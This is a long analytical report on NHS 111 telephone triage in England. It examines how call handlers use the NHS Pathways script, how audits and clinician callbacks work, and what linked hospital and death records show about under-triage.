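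The objection to listing every operation is sound, but NHS Pathways is less purely symptom-based than the reply suggests. Module 0 has its fast route for named conditions. In December 2025 the program also gained a question for patients with adrenal or sickle cell disease whose care plan is to ring 999 in a crisis, according to NHS England's *NHS Pathways system update* (2025) for that month. Call handlers could address one of Lee's concerns without a list of operations by asking anyone who mentions recent surgery whether the hospital gave them warning signs to look out for. This would add little time because most callers have not had surgery. NHS England answered that the management plan route already covers this and agreed to review the training for it, but call handlers still have to think of choosing that route.

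More prompts for call handlers might not have saved Yohanes. The call handler got her to a clinician quickly, and the clinician, who knew about the surgery, decided on home care. NHS England said it could not comment on how individual clinical services work, but that medical history should be a key factor in any clinical assessment.

### What the central team can and cannot see

People who review thousands of calls can find errors that nobody would notice on a single call. For example, the NHS Pathways menu of time limits used to list the shortest first, and some clinicians chose that option because it was at the top. They had no way of knowing that colleagues were doing the same. NHS England reversed the order in September 2025.

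The program can also include specialist knowledge that few call handlers, or even nurses, would have. Since January 2025 it has treated anyone who collapses unconscious during sport as being in cardiac arrest, even if they seem to be breathing regularly. Resuscitation Council UK had published the guidance behind this rule 13 months earlier.

However, the team can act only on incidents reported to it. It formally received the Yohanes case on 30 July 2026, 18 months after the calls and six weeks after Lee's report, and reviewed it the next day. At the start of July, NHS England's *Clinical enquiry log* listed only two priority 1 or 2 enquiries for 2026, although services triage about 13 million calls in six months. The count may be low because the content rarely causes serious harm. It also excludes coroners' cases, which have a separate category, and includes other incidents only if the provider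 suspected that the program played a part or that changing it could help. If a caller follows advice to see a pharmacist and dies a week later, the provider may never hear of the death.

Even a case that reaches the reviewers may not change the questions. After the death of a baby, Oscar Keenan, in 2024, NHS England (2025) concluded that the algorithm had worked as intended and that the call handler should have fetched a clinician because of the baby's audible breathing. NHS Digital had reached a similar conclusion about Hannah Royle, whose parents' calls should have gone to a clinician, and two royal colleges recommended no change to the abdominal pain questions. NHS England's reply about Oliver Shelley also stressed getting clinical help early when the right route is unclear. These conclusions may all be correct, but in the hardest calls they rely on a call handler without clinical training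 to recognise that the script no longer fits the patient.

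## What call handlers do with the script

Call handlers have to keep to a script, but they decide which answers go into the program. Unless a clinical adviser happens to be listening in, they also decide which calls a clinician hears about in time to help.

### The rules

The NHS Pathways licence requires ten weeks of training for call handlers, including supervised practice, according to a government answer republished on Parallel Parliament. Trainees learn to work through the questions as the program presents them, without reciting them. The software allows some rewording and suggests prompts for unclear answers, as Pope, Halford and colleagues (2013) explain in *Using computer decision support systems in NHS emergency and urgent care*. If a caller reports chest pain, for example, the call handler can ask whether it is crushing, shooting or aching. NHS England's reply to the coroner in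 the Yohanes case, *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), describes this questioning, called probing, as part of the program's safety design.

Call handlers must also recognise a "complex call" and either ask a clinician for help or transfer the caller. The training motto is "If in doubt, shout." NHS England defines a complex call as one that is not straightforward or that takes call handlers to the limits of their knowledge or experience. This includes calls in which medicines, procedures or medical terms complicate triage.

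Following the script can conflict with probing the caller's answers. In an invented example, a man rings about his wife's back pain, and the call handler asks, as scripted, whether she is too ill to carry on as normal. "Not really," he says, "she's just not herself." The call handler could follow the script exactly by recording "no" and moving on. Instead, the call handler asks in what way she isn't herself, and the man says she has just called him by her brother's name, a possible sign of confusion that recording "no" would have missed.

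The call handler probed well, but the answer suggests confusion, which the script may not cover for several more questions, if at all. If the call handler now asks when the confusion began, one auditor might call it probing and another might call it deviating from the script. Fetching a clinician would settle the matter, but the call handler has to realise that a muddled name could be important. Investigators found missed cues in the NHS 111 call about William Mead, a one-year-old who died of sepsis in 2014.

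Letting call handlers reword questions can also hide a problem. If the call handler had asked, "But she's awake and talking to you, isn't she?", the man would have said yes, and the confusion would not have come up.

### Watching call handlers at work

Turnbull, Pope and colleagues (2014), in *The work, workforce, technology and organisational implications of the ‘111’ single point*, studied what call handlers do in practice. In 2011 and 2012 they spent 356 hours observing five NHS 111 call centres and the urgent care centres linked to them. They also held six focus groups with 47 staff and sent a survey that 41% of call centre staff answered.

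The same group had already studied NHS Pathways in a 999 control room, an urgent care line and an out-of-hours GP service. *Ethnography and survey analysis of a computer decision support system* (Pope, Turnbull and colleagues, 2011) reports that work, which involved nearly 500 hours of observation between 2008 and 2010. Both studies are old, and neither tracked what happened to patients. They are good evidence of how people use a script, but not of how often today's call handlers do the same things or whether patients come to harm.

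Much of the work was rewording the script's questions so that callers understood them. One call handler said that some parents answer yes when asked whether a child is "floppy and lifeless", even if the baby is only sleepy, and recording that "yes" would send an ambulance. The call handler therefore asked whether the child was like a rag doll or just a bit lethargic. Another had learned to reword a question about "ripping or tearing" pain because everyone said yes to it.

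New call handlers often had high ambulance rates, which Turnbull and colleagues attribute partly to a lack of practice in probing. This gives some support to Turner's hope, after the NHS 111 pilots, that the service would become less cautious as staff gained confidence. But a falling ambulance rate could also mean that staff had learned to avoid the answers that lead to an ambulance.

Some experienced staff influenced the outcome of calls. When they sensed that an ambulance was unnecessary, they went back and repeated a question, and sometimes the answer changed. One said they rarely followed a pathway to the end and could word a question to change the response. Less often, staff restarted a call to make sure it led to an ambulance. Call handlers have no authority to downgrade a result, but repeating a question until the answer changes has the same effect. The result then looks like the program's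 own, and no clinician has approved the change.

Steering the program can be sensible. A call handler told Pope and colleagues about a breathless woman who rang from the top floor of a chemist's shop. Her answers were leading the program towards an emergency response. The call handler asked whether she was always like this, decided that the walk upstairs explained it, and arranged a prescription instead. That was probably right, but the call handler could not examine her, and breathlessness on the stairs can also be a sign of heart or lung disease.

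Local pressures influenced which outcomes staff favoured. All five NHS 111 sites discouraged unnecessary ambulances. The 999 control room in the earlier study displayed each call handler's ambulance rate on the wall, labelled with a number that only that person could recognise. At the two sites that had previously run out-of-hours GP services, staff disliked the result "see your own GP within three days". They often booked an earlier appointment or passed the call to a clinician, because callers used to get a doctor the same weekend.

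### When call handlers ask for a clinician

The five sites used the same program, but Turnbull and colleagues found that call handlers who were unsure did different things:

| Site | Provider | What call handlers tended to do when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ambulance service | Take the call as far as they could, then ask a non-clinical supervisor or another call handler |
| 2 | Out-of-hours GP service | Ask a supervisor or another call handler, because the clinical advisers worked elsewhere |
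| 3 | Ambulance service | Ask a clinical adviser in the same small room, who might already be listening |
| 4 | Out-of-hours GP service | Stop the triage early and transfer the caller to a clinical adviser |
| 5 | Commercial company | Take the call as far as they could before asking a clinical adviser |

A call handler with a vague worry could get a clinician's opinion in seconds at site 3, but had to telephone one at site 2. Transfer figures did not capture this difference. Site 3 transferred fewer calls than the others, probably because its clinical advisers gave so much informal help.

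Call handlers sometimes had only a vague worry to act on. At site 3, a mother rang about her child's eyes and wondered whether it was hay fever. The program recommended seeing an optician within three days. The call handler felt that this wasn't right and passed the call to a paramedic, who agreed to take it. No script can list that feeling as a reason to transfer a call, and a call handler who trusted the program completely would have ended the call.

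At site 4, a 78-year-old man rang with shortness of breath and pain when he coughed or moved. Doctors had recently told him he had a collapsed lung. The script's result was that he should see a GP within 12 hours. He said travelling would be too tiring, and the call handler transferred him to a nurse. The observer recorded this as an example of a call handler being reluctant to finish a call alone. But it looks like a complex call under NHS England's current definition, and the transfer looks right.

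Call handlers had several reasons to hesitate before leaving the script. Trainers at sites 1 and 5 taught them to complete calls themselves where possible. A clinical adviser at site 4 complained that call handlers passed on far too many calls early, usually citing "complex medical history". Pope and colleagues often heard in the 999 control room that anyone who followed the system could not go wrong. When a result was wrong, staff usually blamed the caller's answers or the call handler's use of the program, so a call handler who left the script on a mistaken hunch would have had little defence.

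*Risk work in NHS 111* (Turnbull, Prichard and colleagues, 2017) describes call handlers as "interpreters of risk" who feel responsible for the result and pass some of that risk to others. Transferring a call makes the clinician responsible for the decision, and reading a description back makes the caller responsible for its accuracy. Staff at site 4 were especially worried about getting a result wrong, which helps to explain why they transferred so many calls.

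In Turnbull and colleagues' survey, 70% of non-clinical staff agreed that call handlers could safely assess calls with NHS Pathways, but only 27% of clinical staff did. The clinical group included people at urgent care centres, who saw the patients NHS 111 sent them and may have remembered the odd referrals best. Clinical advisers were needed in the call centre, according to 94% of non-clinical staff and 89% of clinical staff.

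### What the monthly audit rewards

At the sites in both studies, auditors reviewed at least five calls per handler each month. The NHS Pathways team designed the scoring tool, and providers had to use it to run the program. In the 999 control room, auditors also looked at how often each handler sent an ambulance, and anyone who did badly faced more audits and retraining. Ambulance services that use MPDS also score compliance with their script.

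According to Pope and colleagues, the underlying purpose of the audits was to check that call handlers followed the system rather than their own judgement. The audit tool covered call control, questioning, listening, communication, giving advice and using the software. One manager explained that auditors could catch experienced staff who recited the questions from memory, because the questions were on the recording but the software had not registered the clicks.

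The audit did not score some of the skills on which supervision depends, including asking for support when unsure and judging when to override the program. A call handler could therefore get full marks for a smooth call that should have gone to a clinician. Pope and colleagues asked 103 call handlers in three services to rate the importance of various skills out of 10. Asking for support averaged between 9.3 and 9.6, slightly higher in each service than any skill the audit scored. Judging when to override the program averaged between 8.2 and 8.9.

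Clinicians faced a similar problem. Managers at site 4 wanted nurses who took over a call to check the call handler's work and continue from there. When one nurse told the focus group that she could lose two points in an audit for repeating too much, a colleague replied that losing two points was better than losing a life.

Auditors did not always agree on when call handlers should use their own judgement. One 999 call handler went beyond the script to stay on the line with a suicidal caller, and a clinical supervisor told them off severely. A couple of weeks later the call handler did something similar, and a different supervisor praised it as common sense. Almost half of the 999 call handlers in the survey thought the audit team was inconsistent.

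Still, checking adherence to the script can protect patients. A call handler at site 5 scored 25% on a call about earache after relying on experience and skipping questions because the outcome seemed obvious. The call handler never found out that the patient also had a rash, which following the script would have revealed. The call handler described the audit as a wake-up call and reported later scores of 95% or 100%.

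By reviewing five calls a month, an auditor can notice that a call handler habitually skips questions, but won't find many under-triaged patients. On the invented helpline described earlier, one in 77 callers given a non-urgent result was seriously ill, so an auditor who reviewed five random non-urgent calls a month would find one such caller about every 15 months. It is therefore tempting to score how closely the handler followed the process, which an auditor can judge on every call.

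The scoring may have improved since these studies. NHS England says the monthly audits now cover a range of skills, including effective probing. That should reward a call handler who asks what "not herself" means. Its account does not mention credit for asking a clinician at the right moment.

### How much discretion should call handlers have?

Call handlers cannot use the program without discretion. They have to choose the main symptom, decide whether "a bit lifeless" means lifeless, and notice when an answer does not fit. At site 3, a call handler was unsure whether to use the pathway for palpitations or the one for drugs and solvents for a man with a racing heart. After the call, the call handler tried different routes on a training laptop to see where they led. Turnbull and colleagues conclude that this kind of flexibility helped make NHS Pathways workable, but they argue that training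 and audits encouraged the idea that call handlers did not need it.

The case against discretion is that it brings back the variation the script was meant to remove. Two people with the same symptoms may get different results because one call handler asked a question twice. Staff can also become careless. One told the observers that he knew the questions so well that he went through them very fast and might miss something.

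Replacing call handlers with clinicians would not remove the variation. *The effect of attitude to risk on decisions made by nurses* examined 231,112 calls taken by 211 nurses at Scotland's NHS 24, who also used decision software. The nurses advised self-care in 16% of calls overall, but the tenth who advised it most did so at three times the rate of the tenth who advised it least. Nurses' attitudes to risk were associated with how often they gave this advice. Variation does not prove that anyone was unsafe, since the nurses who advised self-care most may have been the best at recognising minor illness. Turnbull and colleagues could not tell whether the differences between their five sites affected patients.

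The risk depends on how call handlers use their discretion. An unnecessary request for help takes up a few minutes of a clinician's time and delays any other callers who are waiting. Steering a call towards a milder result can leave a seriously ill patient in a slow queue without any clinician knowing. NHS England's rules encourage call handlers to ask for help but do not allow them to downgrade a result. Auditors could check whether staff follow these rules by having a clinician listen to calls that ended without clinical help and judge whether the call handler should have asked for it.

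## Clinical advisers and callbacks after an NHS 111 call

Patients may speak to a clinician because the call handler has doubts or because the disposition (the triage result) requires it. In the second case, the call handler transfers the caller or adds the case to a callback queue. At HUC, an NHS 111 provider, paramedics and nurses in the call centre take these calls, with GPs and pharmacists available to support them.

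### Who gets a second assessment

Sexton, Atherton and colleagues (2023), in *Clinician-led secondary triage in England’s urgent care delivery*, compared call handlers' results with those of the nurses who assessed the same patients afterwards. Only some callers get that second assessment. Sexton and colleagues give a rough breakdown of where callers go, based on national figures for 2019/20:

| Result of the call handler's assessment | Share of callers | Does a clinician reassess the patient by telephone? |
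|---|---|---|
| Ambulance or emergency department | 24% | Sometimes |
| Referral to an urgent care provider | 50% | Usually |
| Referral to another service | 8% | Not normally |
| Self-care | 15% | Not normally |

If a call handler wrongly advises self-care at home, the mistake usually goes unnoticed until the patient calls again or goes to another service.

The 15% probably overstates how many people this affects today. NHS England counted 1.5 million self-care results in 2025/26, or 9% of the total, including advice from clinicians. If clinicians gave self-care advice all year at the June 2026 rate of 14.4%, they accounted for about 1.1 million of these results, leaving roughly 370,000 callers with no clinician involved.

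NHS 111 referred 7.5 million people to primary care in 2025/26. The GP or urgent care service is meant to provide a second check, but it can do so only if the patient reaches it. *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* followed 56,102 calls that ended in this kind of referral in the Bradford and Airedale area in 2021. A clinical adviser was involved in 17.5% of them, and advisers rarely took over even the more urgent ones. In the next 72 hours, primary care was the first service to deal with the patient in 48% of cases, and in 39% the patient had no contact with any health service.

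NHS Pathways gave the most urgent referrals, 10,348 calls, a one-hour limit, but only 2,273 of these patients (22%) had primary care as their first contact within the hour. The study's own figure is 37% because it excludes patients who went elsewhere first or had no contact. A quarter of the one-hour group had no recorded contact within three days, though some of them will have felt better. The study also covers a pandemic year, and it counts contacts with integrated urgent care services separately, so the share who spoke to a clinician in time may be higher. Even so, many patients whose triage result called for a prompt second opinion did not get one.

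### The duty to have a clinician available

The NHS Pathways licence requires clinicians at all hours, and they must be "immediately accessible" to call handlers during live calls. NHS England describes this access as a core control of the system.

This duty covers help for call handlers but not prompt callbacks to patients. A provider could meet it with one nurse in the call centre answering call handlers' questions while a hundred patients wait for a callback.

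The national statistics don't show whether providers meet it. NHS England's monthly collection counts transfers and callbacks, but not how often call handlers ask for help or how long they wait for an answer. It also doesn't count the clinicians on shift, although NHS England expects providers to share workforce and capacity data separately. The Bradford records similarly omitted cases where a clinician advised a call handler without taking over the call.

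Clinicians should make at least 90% of callbacks within the agreed time, a target that has not changed since 2023/24. "Immediately" means within 20 minutes. The timing stops when the clinician first tries to ring, even if nobody answers, but when clinicians review less urgent ambulance results, it runs until they are speaking to the caller.

NHS England gives callback times much less prominence than the speed of answering calls. Its *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection (IUCADC inc. NHS111) Statistics* (2026) lists spreadsheets that contain the results against the callback target. The written summary for June 2026 gives the average time to answer a call, 81 seconds, but omits callback times.

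The underlying data are also incomplete. In NHS England's *IUCADC Data Quality Statement April 2025* (2025), one area listed its callback times for NHS 111 Online users as unavailable, although the formula for the target includes them. Yorkshire Ambulance Service noted that its contracts did not yet reflect that month's changes to the indicators. NHS England planned to set up an expert group on clinical callbacks during 2026, which suggests it was not satisfied with the current measure.

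According to NHS England's *NHS 111 MDS Dec 2020 Statistical Note* (2020), NHS 111 offered a callback to 18.9% of the callers it answered in November 2020, and 30.8% of callbacks came within 10 minutes. Many of the slower callbacks had a limit of an hour or more, so the figure doesn't show how many were late.

### What the nurses changed

National data make it hard to tell what clinicians do with the calls they reassess, because providers report only the final disposition, not the call handler's original result. The exceptions are the separate counts for less urgent ambulances and emergency treatment centres.

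Sexton and colleagues had both results. They obtained records of 289,810 calls that 259 nurses triaged for four urgent care providers between April 2019 and October 2020, using Odyssey instead of NHS Pathways. One provider had an older version of Odyssey, so they excluded it from the comparison. They also excluded 66,687 calls that had come from services other than NHS 111 and had no first rating, and 12,153 that had more than one, which left 98,946 calls.

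The nurses downgraded 72,836 of these calls (74%), upgraded 11,596 (12%) and kept 14,514 (15%) at the same level. Sexton and colleagues show how the calls were spread across the levels before and after:

| How soon the patient needs care | Call handler's result | Nurse's result |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | – | 2.0% |
| Within 1 hour | 36.9% | 3.7% |
| Within 2 hours | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| Within 4–6 hours | 16.0% | 38.2% |
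| Within 24 hours | 11.4% | 11.6% |
| Routine appointment | 0.4% | 11.2% |
| Self-care or no urgency | 1.1% | 18.7% |

The first row starts empty because call handlers send obvious emergencies straight to an ambulance or an emergency department. Nurses then moved 2% of calls, nearly 2,000, into that row. These patients apparently needed emergency care while they were waiting to speak to a nurse, which is the best reason to worry about callback delays.

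The largest shift was towards less urgent care. Nurses downgraded 92% of the calls that came to them as "within 1 hour", and sent 17% of that group to self-care. They also upgraded 9% of the 11,263 patients initially triaged as needing care within 24 hours, deciding that they were emergencies or needed care within two hours.

Nurses upgraded 63% of the roughly 1,000 calls that arrived with a self-care result. Self-care was the lowest level, so they could only keep that result or upgrade it. The starting level similarly limited changes to "within 1 hour" calls, which had one level above them and five below. Most callers with a self-care result never speak to a nurse, and something had presumably prompted these referrals, so the 63% can't be applied to callers nobody reviews. The figure is still a good reason to ring back a random sample of those callers to find out how many a nurse would upgrade.

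Nurses upgraded calls about chest pain and breathlessness most. Compared with calls about abdominal pain, the odds of an upgrade were 2.68 times as high for chest pain and 1.62 times as high for breathlessness. Earache and dizziness had the highest odds of a downgrade. Sexton and colleagues see the upgrades as a sign that call handlers and NHS Pathways underestimate the risk in some of these calls. That is plausible, but the recorded symptom is the one the nurse chose when opening Odyssey, so the nurse's suspicions could have influenced both the symptom recorded and the decision to upgrade. For example, if a patient rang about an aching shoulder and the nurse suspected a heart problem, the nurse might have started with the chest pain questions and then upgraded the call.

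### Differences between nurses

Whether a call was upgraded or downgraded also depended on which nurse rang back. Sexton and colleagues estimated how likely each nurse was to make either change, after allowing for differences in the calls. Excluding the most extreme 2.5% of nurses at each end, the odds of an upgrade were 5.15 times as high for the nurse most likely to upgrade as for the nurse least likely to. The equivalent ratio for downgrades was 4.71.

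The difference is smaller in percentages. The middle nurse upgraded 10.7% of calls and downgraded 74.5%. If the range is spread evenly around those figures on the odds scale, it runs from about 5% to 21% for upgrades and about 57% to 86% for downgrades. Most nurses were closer together than that, with half downgrading between 69% and 79% of their calls.

The gap was much wider for the share of calls that ended as urgent, meaning care within six hours. The odds ratio was 55, which by the same method is a range from roughly 14% to 90% of calls. This analysis also included calls from services other than NHS 111.

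Sexton and colleagues adjusted for the patient's age, sex, neighbourhood and symptom, and for the provider, the day and the time. For upgrades and downgrades, they also adjusted for the length of the call and the nurse's experience with the software. These adjustments did not include the call handler's rating. A nurse who mostly worked on the one-hour queue would have downgraded more calls than a colleague on the 24-hour queue, even if their judgement was identical. Some of the variation may therefore come from how the providers shared out the work.

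Probably not all of it does. If two nurses take similar calls, and one downgrades 57% of them while the other downgrades 86%, they can't both be right every time. Either of two neighbouring levels may be acceptable for a borderline patient, but the spread is strong evidence that some nurses were making mistakes, though it doesn't show which ones.

### Does the conversion between the programs inflate the downgrades?

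NHS Pathways and Odyssey divide up time differently, so Sexton and colleagues, with help from a clinician on their team, assigned each NHS Pathways time limit to one of Odyssey's seven levels by hand. If they placed a limit one level too high, a nurse who agreed with the call handler would appear to have downgraded the call.

The before-and-after percentages allow a rough test of how much this could matter. Suppose that "within 1 hour" and "within 2 hours" really meant the same thing. Of all the calls, 71.2% started in that combined group and only 20.3% ended there or higher, so nurses must have moved at least 51% of all calls to something slower. The same sum works for broader groups:

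| Levels treated as one | Share of calls at these levels or higher, before | After | Minimum share downgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 hours | 71.2% | 20.3% | 51% |
| Everything up to 6 hours | 87.2% | 58.5% | 29% |
| Everything up to 24 hours | 98.6% | 70.1% | 28% |

These are minimums, because upgrades partly cancel out downgrades in the totals. Even if every call that ended at "within 2 hours" had started at "within 1 hour", 52% of the one-hour calls would still have dropped by two levels or more. Misplaced boundaries may well account for some of the 74%, but they can't account for the general shift towards less urgent care. They don't affect the emergency upgrades either, since no call started at that level.

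The meaning of the time limits is harder to test. A result such as "speak to a clinician within 2 hours" sets how soon the conversation should happen, while the nurse's result sets how soon the patient needs care after it. Suppose a nurse rings after 90 minutes and arranges for the patient to see a GP within six hours. The nurse has done what the call handler's result required, yet this counts as a downgrade in the comparison. Even self-care advice would not contradict the first result, because the call handler had asked only for a conversation.

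The study's main percentages do not separate results that recommended a conversation from those that recommended an examination. In the Bradford data, 29% of the primary care results were for a telephone consultation. If the mix was similar here, the problem affects a substantial minority of calls, and the true rate of disagreement is lower than 74%. Patients may also improve while they wait, so both ratings could have been right when they were made.

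### Independent judgement, but was it right?

Whatever the exact rate, these nurses were not automatically approving the call handlers' results. The working arrangements made that difficult, because each nurse spoke to the patient, went through a new set of questions in Odyssey and selected a result, which takes more thought than clicking "accept" on an existing one. There is no reason to expect the same independence from a clinician who reviews a recommendation on a screen and can accept it with a click.

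The nurses may have relied on Odyssey instead. The study compares the result each nurse selected with the call handler's, but does not report how often nurses departed from Odyssey's recommendations. Part of the 74% could therefore be a disagreement between two algorithms, one more cautious than the other. The variation between nurses suggests this is not the whole explanation, because nurses who simply accepted Odyssey's advice about similar patients should have ended up with similar results. But the nurses also decided which questions to open and how to record the answers, so Odyssey could have given different nurses different advice about the same patient.

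Nurses have clinical training and hear the story second, so their results are probably better on average. But they can't examine the patient, and they may feel pressure to downgrade. In 2023/24 NHS England expected at least 15% of callers to receive self-care advice after clinical input. Few callers reach a nurse with a self-care result, so nurses could meet that target only by downgrading. The target was set after the calls in this study and is no longer used, but downgrades counted towards it whether or not they were safe.

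Sexton and colleagues conclude from the scale of the changes that triage by non-clinicians cannot be relied on alone, but they acknowledge that they can't judge the safety of the two-step system without knowing what happened to the patients. This limits their conclusion, because a disagreement between the two assessments doesn't show which one was wrong. If one in 100 of the downgrades was a mistake, the nurses under-triaged about 730 patients; at three in 100, the figure would be about 2,200, more than the number they moved up to emergency care. Researchers have to follow the patients to hospital to find out which rate is closer to the truth, as Sexton's group did in its later study.

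## Checking triage against later admissions and deaths

Researchers look for mistaken downgrades by linking the record of each call to the same patient's hospital and death records. This method, called record linkage, can cover far more calls than an audit because nobody has to listen to them. But what happens to patients afterwards is only a rough guide to how ill they were during the call.

### Linking a call to a hospital stay

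Suppose the nurse who rang back the father with stomach pain in the invented call decided that he could see a GP the next day, and a hospital admitted him with a blocked bowel at ten the next morning. The NHS 111 provider has a record of the nurse's advice and the hospital has a record of the admission, but neither has both records.

Researchers first have to establish that the triage record and the later admission or death record belong to the same patient. Mason, Stone and colleagues (2022) describe in *Creating a Real-World Linked Research Platform* how they did this for CUREd, a database of 29 million calls, ambulance incidents, emergency department visits and admissions in Yorkshire and the Humber. The best link is the NHS number, which is unique to each patient. A valid number appeared in 96.3% of NHS 111 calls and 99.7% of admissions, but in only 14.4% of ambulance incidents.

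For records without a number, a program compared details such as sex, date of birth and postcode. For the remaining ambulance journeys, it compared patients who had reached the same hospital at about the same time, adding points for each detail that matched and subtracting points for each that didn't. A missed match would make it look as if the father had stayed at home, and a false match could add somebody else's admission to his record.

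The researchers then choose how long after the call to count admissions and deaths. The father's admission would count in a 24-hour window. A 30-day window includes illnesses that develop slowly, but it also includes unrelated events, such as a fall three weeks later.

They also have to decide which ratings count as urgent. If the cut-off is "within 6 hours", the father's next-day appointment counts as non-urgent and he is potentially under-triaged. Finally, they sort the callers into the same four groups as in the invented table of 1,000 callers, with admission in place of serious illness, and calculate sensitivity and specificity.

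### Following 98,946 calls for a day

Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, checked the calls in which nurses had downgraded 74% of the call handlers' results against later hospital use. Within 24 hours of the second assessment, 20,745 patients (21%) had gone to an emergency department or been admitted to hospital. Hospitals admitted 7,931 of them, including 1,976 who did not go through an emergency department.

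With the cut-off at six hours, call handlers had a sensitivity of 94.1% for admission and clinicians 81.5%. Applying these percentages to the 7,931 admitted patients, and combining them with the overall spread of ratings, gives approximate counts:

| | Call handlers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted, rated as needing care within 6 hours | 7,463 | 6,464 |
| Admitted, rated less urgent | 468 | 1,467 |
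| Not admitted, rated as needing care within 6 hours | 78,800 | 51,400 |
| Not admitted, rated less urgent | 12,200 | 39,600 |
| Sensitivity | 94.1% | 81.5% |
| Specificity (estimated) | 13% | 44% |

The clinicians' assessments raised the number of admitted patients rated non-urgent by about 1,000 and reduced the number of other callers rated urgent by about 27,400. As a group, the clinicians resemble Nurse C in the invented example, who rated far more callers correctly overall but left more seriously ill callers in the slow queue.

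Call handlers caught 94.1% of the admitted patients, but they rated 87% of these callers as needing care within six hours. A random selection of 87% of callers would have included about 87% of the admitted patients. Clinicians rated 58.5% of callers as that urgent and caught 81.5% of the admitted patients, a much larger improvement on chance.

Comparing call handlers and clinicians at the same sensitivity is fairer. If the call handlers' cut-off moves to two hours, they catch 82% of the admitted patients, almost the same share as clinicians catch at six hours. Their specificity is then about 30%, against 44% for the clinicians, so they would unnecessarily rate about 12,500 more callers as urgent. The clinicians were therefore better at distinguishing patients who would be admitted from those who would not, and they missed the extra admissions because they were less cautious.

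The drawback is clearer among the 3,003 patients whom emergency departments graded on arrival as needing immediate resuscitation or very urgent care. Call handlers had rated 52.5% of them as needing care within an hour, but clinicians had rated only 23.2% that way. Clinicians had rated 493 of them as less urgent than "within 6 hours", while call handlers had rated 159 that way.

Of the 58 patients who needed immediate resuscitation, clinicians had put eight in the two lowest levels, routine care and self-care, and call handlers had put one there. The self-care level also includes advice to contact a different service, so these patients had not necessarily been told to stay at home.

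The study's two definitions of potential under-triage covered 1,725 callers, or 2.4 for every 100 downgrades, although the call handler had already given some of these callers a low rating. Sexton and colleagues conclude that clinicians generally downgrade calls without risking patients' safety, and note that the 1,725 are only 1.7% of all calls. But most callers did not need a hospital, so that percentage would be low even if clinicians were poor at spotting those who did. Nearly one in five of the patients admitted to hospital had a non-urgent rating.

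About 63% of the patients admitted after a non-urgent rating went home within a day, and a few had come in for planned treatment. More than a quarter were children under five, whom a hospital may admit just to observe for a few hours. The 493 patients with a high grade on arrival are more worrying, since about half of them also needed admission.

### Differences between clinicians, providers and hours

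The chance of potential under-triage depended more on who assessed the call than on anything recorded about the patient. Using the admission definition, the odds were 5.6 times as high at the worst of the three providers as at the best. Among the middle 95% of clinicians, the highest odds were about 16 times the lowest. If the model includes only admitted patients, as its description suggests, and clinicians are spread evenly around the average, these clinicians potentially under-triaged between about 5% and almost half of those patients.

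The clinicians with the most missed admissions did not necessarily have the worst judgement. The measure counts only the patients they missed, not those they correctly kept out of the urgent queue, so a clinician who gives more non-urgent ratings will usually miss more admissions, even with excellent judgement. As with the downgrades, the analysis did not adjust for the call handler's rating, so some clinicians may also have had harder calls. Still, a patient's risk should not vary this much depending on which clinician rings back.

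The odds of potential under-triage were 1.71 times as high for calls between midnight and 6am as for afternoon calls, and 1.66 times as high for calls under five minutes as for calls of 10 to 15 minutes. Sexton and colleagues suggest that clinicians on very short calls may have left some of the program's questions unanswered. Neither pattern was clear when the researchers judged under-triage by the emergency department's grade instead of by admission.

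More experience with the software did not seem to reduce potential under-triage. Clinicians who had triaged more than 2,500 calls had higher odds of it than those who had triaged 1,000 to 1,800, although the differences between all the experience groups could be due to chance. A provider that relies on its most experienced clinicians to check other clinicians' triage should therefore check theirs too.

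### Deaths after calls about COVID-19

Sexton and colleagues used only hospital records, so a patient who died at home would not count as under-triaged. Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues used death registrations as well as hospital records in *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* (2022). They followed 40,261 adults who rang NHS 111 in Yorkshire with possible COVID-19 between March and June 2020. Within 30 days of their first call, 1,200 (3%) had died or needed organ support, such as a ventilator.

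Triage counted as urgent if it led to an ambulance, advice to go to an emergency department, or a clinical assessment within four hours. It was urgent for 890 of the 1,200 callers who died or received organ support, a sensitivity of 74.2%, and specificity was 61.5%. The other 310 were among 24,335 callers triaged to self-care or a non-urgent assessment. The risk of death or organ support in this group averaged 1.3%, but it was about 0.7% for callers triaged to self-care and 2% for those waiting for a non-urgent COVID-19 assessment. The difference suggests that triage had some success in sorting patients, but also that the wait was dangerous for some callers in the second group.

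These results describe NHS 111 as a whole, because the study did not separate call handlers' decisions from clinicians'. About 360 of the 1,200 patients had no recorded hospital admission. Since organ support takes place in hospital, these patients must have died without being admitted, and checking hospital records alone would have missed their deaths. Some may have been too frail for intensive treatment or have chosen to stay at home, so a death does not prove that an ambulance would have helped.

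Sensitivity was higher for deaths and organ support within three days (81.4%) than within the full 30 days, as would be expected if some callers were only mildly ill when they rang. Using each patient's last call before the death or organ support, instead of the first, raised sensitivity only from 74.2% to 77.3%, so later calls corrected few of the errors.

In June 2020 the service began using newer versions of the COVID-19 questions. Sensitivity then rose from 73.2% to 85.7%, but specificity fell from 62.7% to 51.5%. The newer questions seem mainly to have made triage more cautious. The later sensitivity figure is based on only 98 patients who died or needed organ support.

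Marincowitz and colleagues found that, among patients who died or needed organ support, those who rang three or more times had four times the odds of a non-urgent result from their first call, compared with those who rang once. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a patient sent to hospital after the first call has no reason to ring again. The pattern persisted when they used the last call instead, but the estimate for three or more calls became very imprecise. They passed the finding to the ambulance service that ran NHS 111 in Yorkshire. A rule that a clinician must speak to anyone who rings again about the same illness would be easy to apply, because call handlers would not have to judge how ill the caller sounds.

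### People who went to hospital anyway

Another way to look for under-triage is to count callers who went to an emergency department after NHS 111 had directed them elsewhere. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, used CUREd to follow 3.6 million calls about adults for 48 hours. Their results can make triage look worse than useless:

| Result of the call | Callers | Went to a major emergency department | Admitted, as a share of those who went | Admitted, as a share of all callers |
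|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 417,537 | 69.7% | 50.9% | 35.5% |
| Go to an emergency department | 241,174 | 68.6% | 15.8% | 10.9% |
| Primary care or self-care | 2,767,106 | 10.5% | 36.7% | 3.8% |

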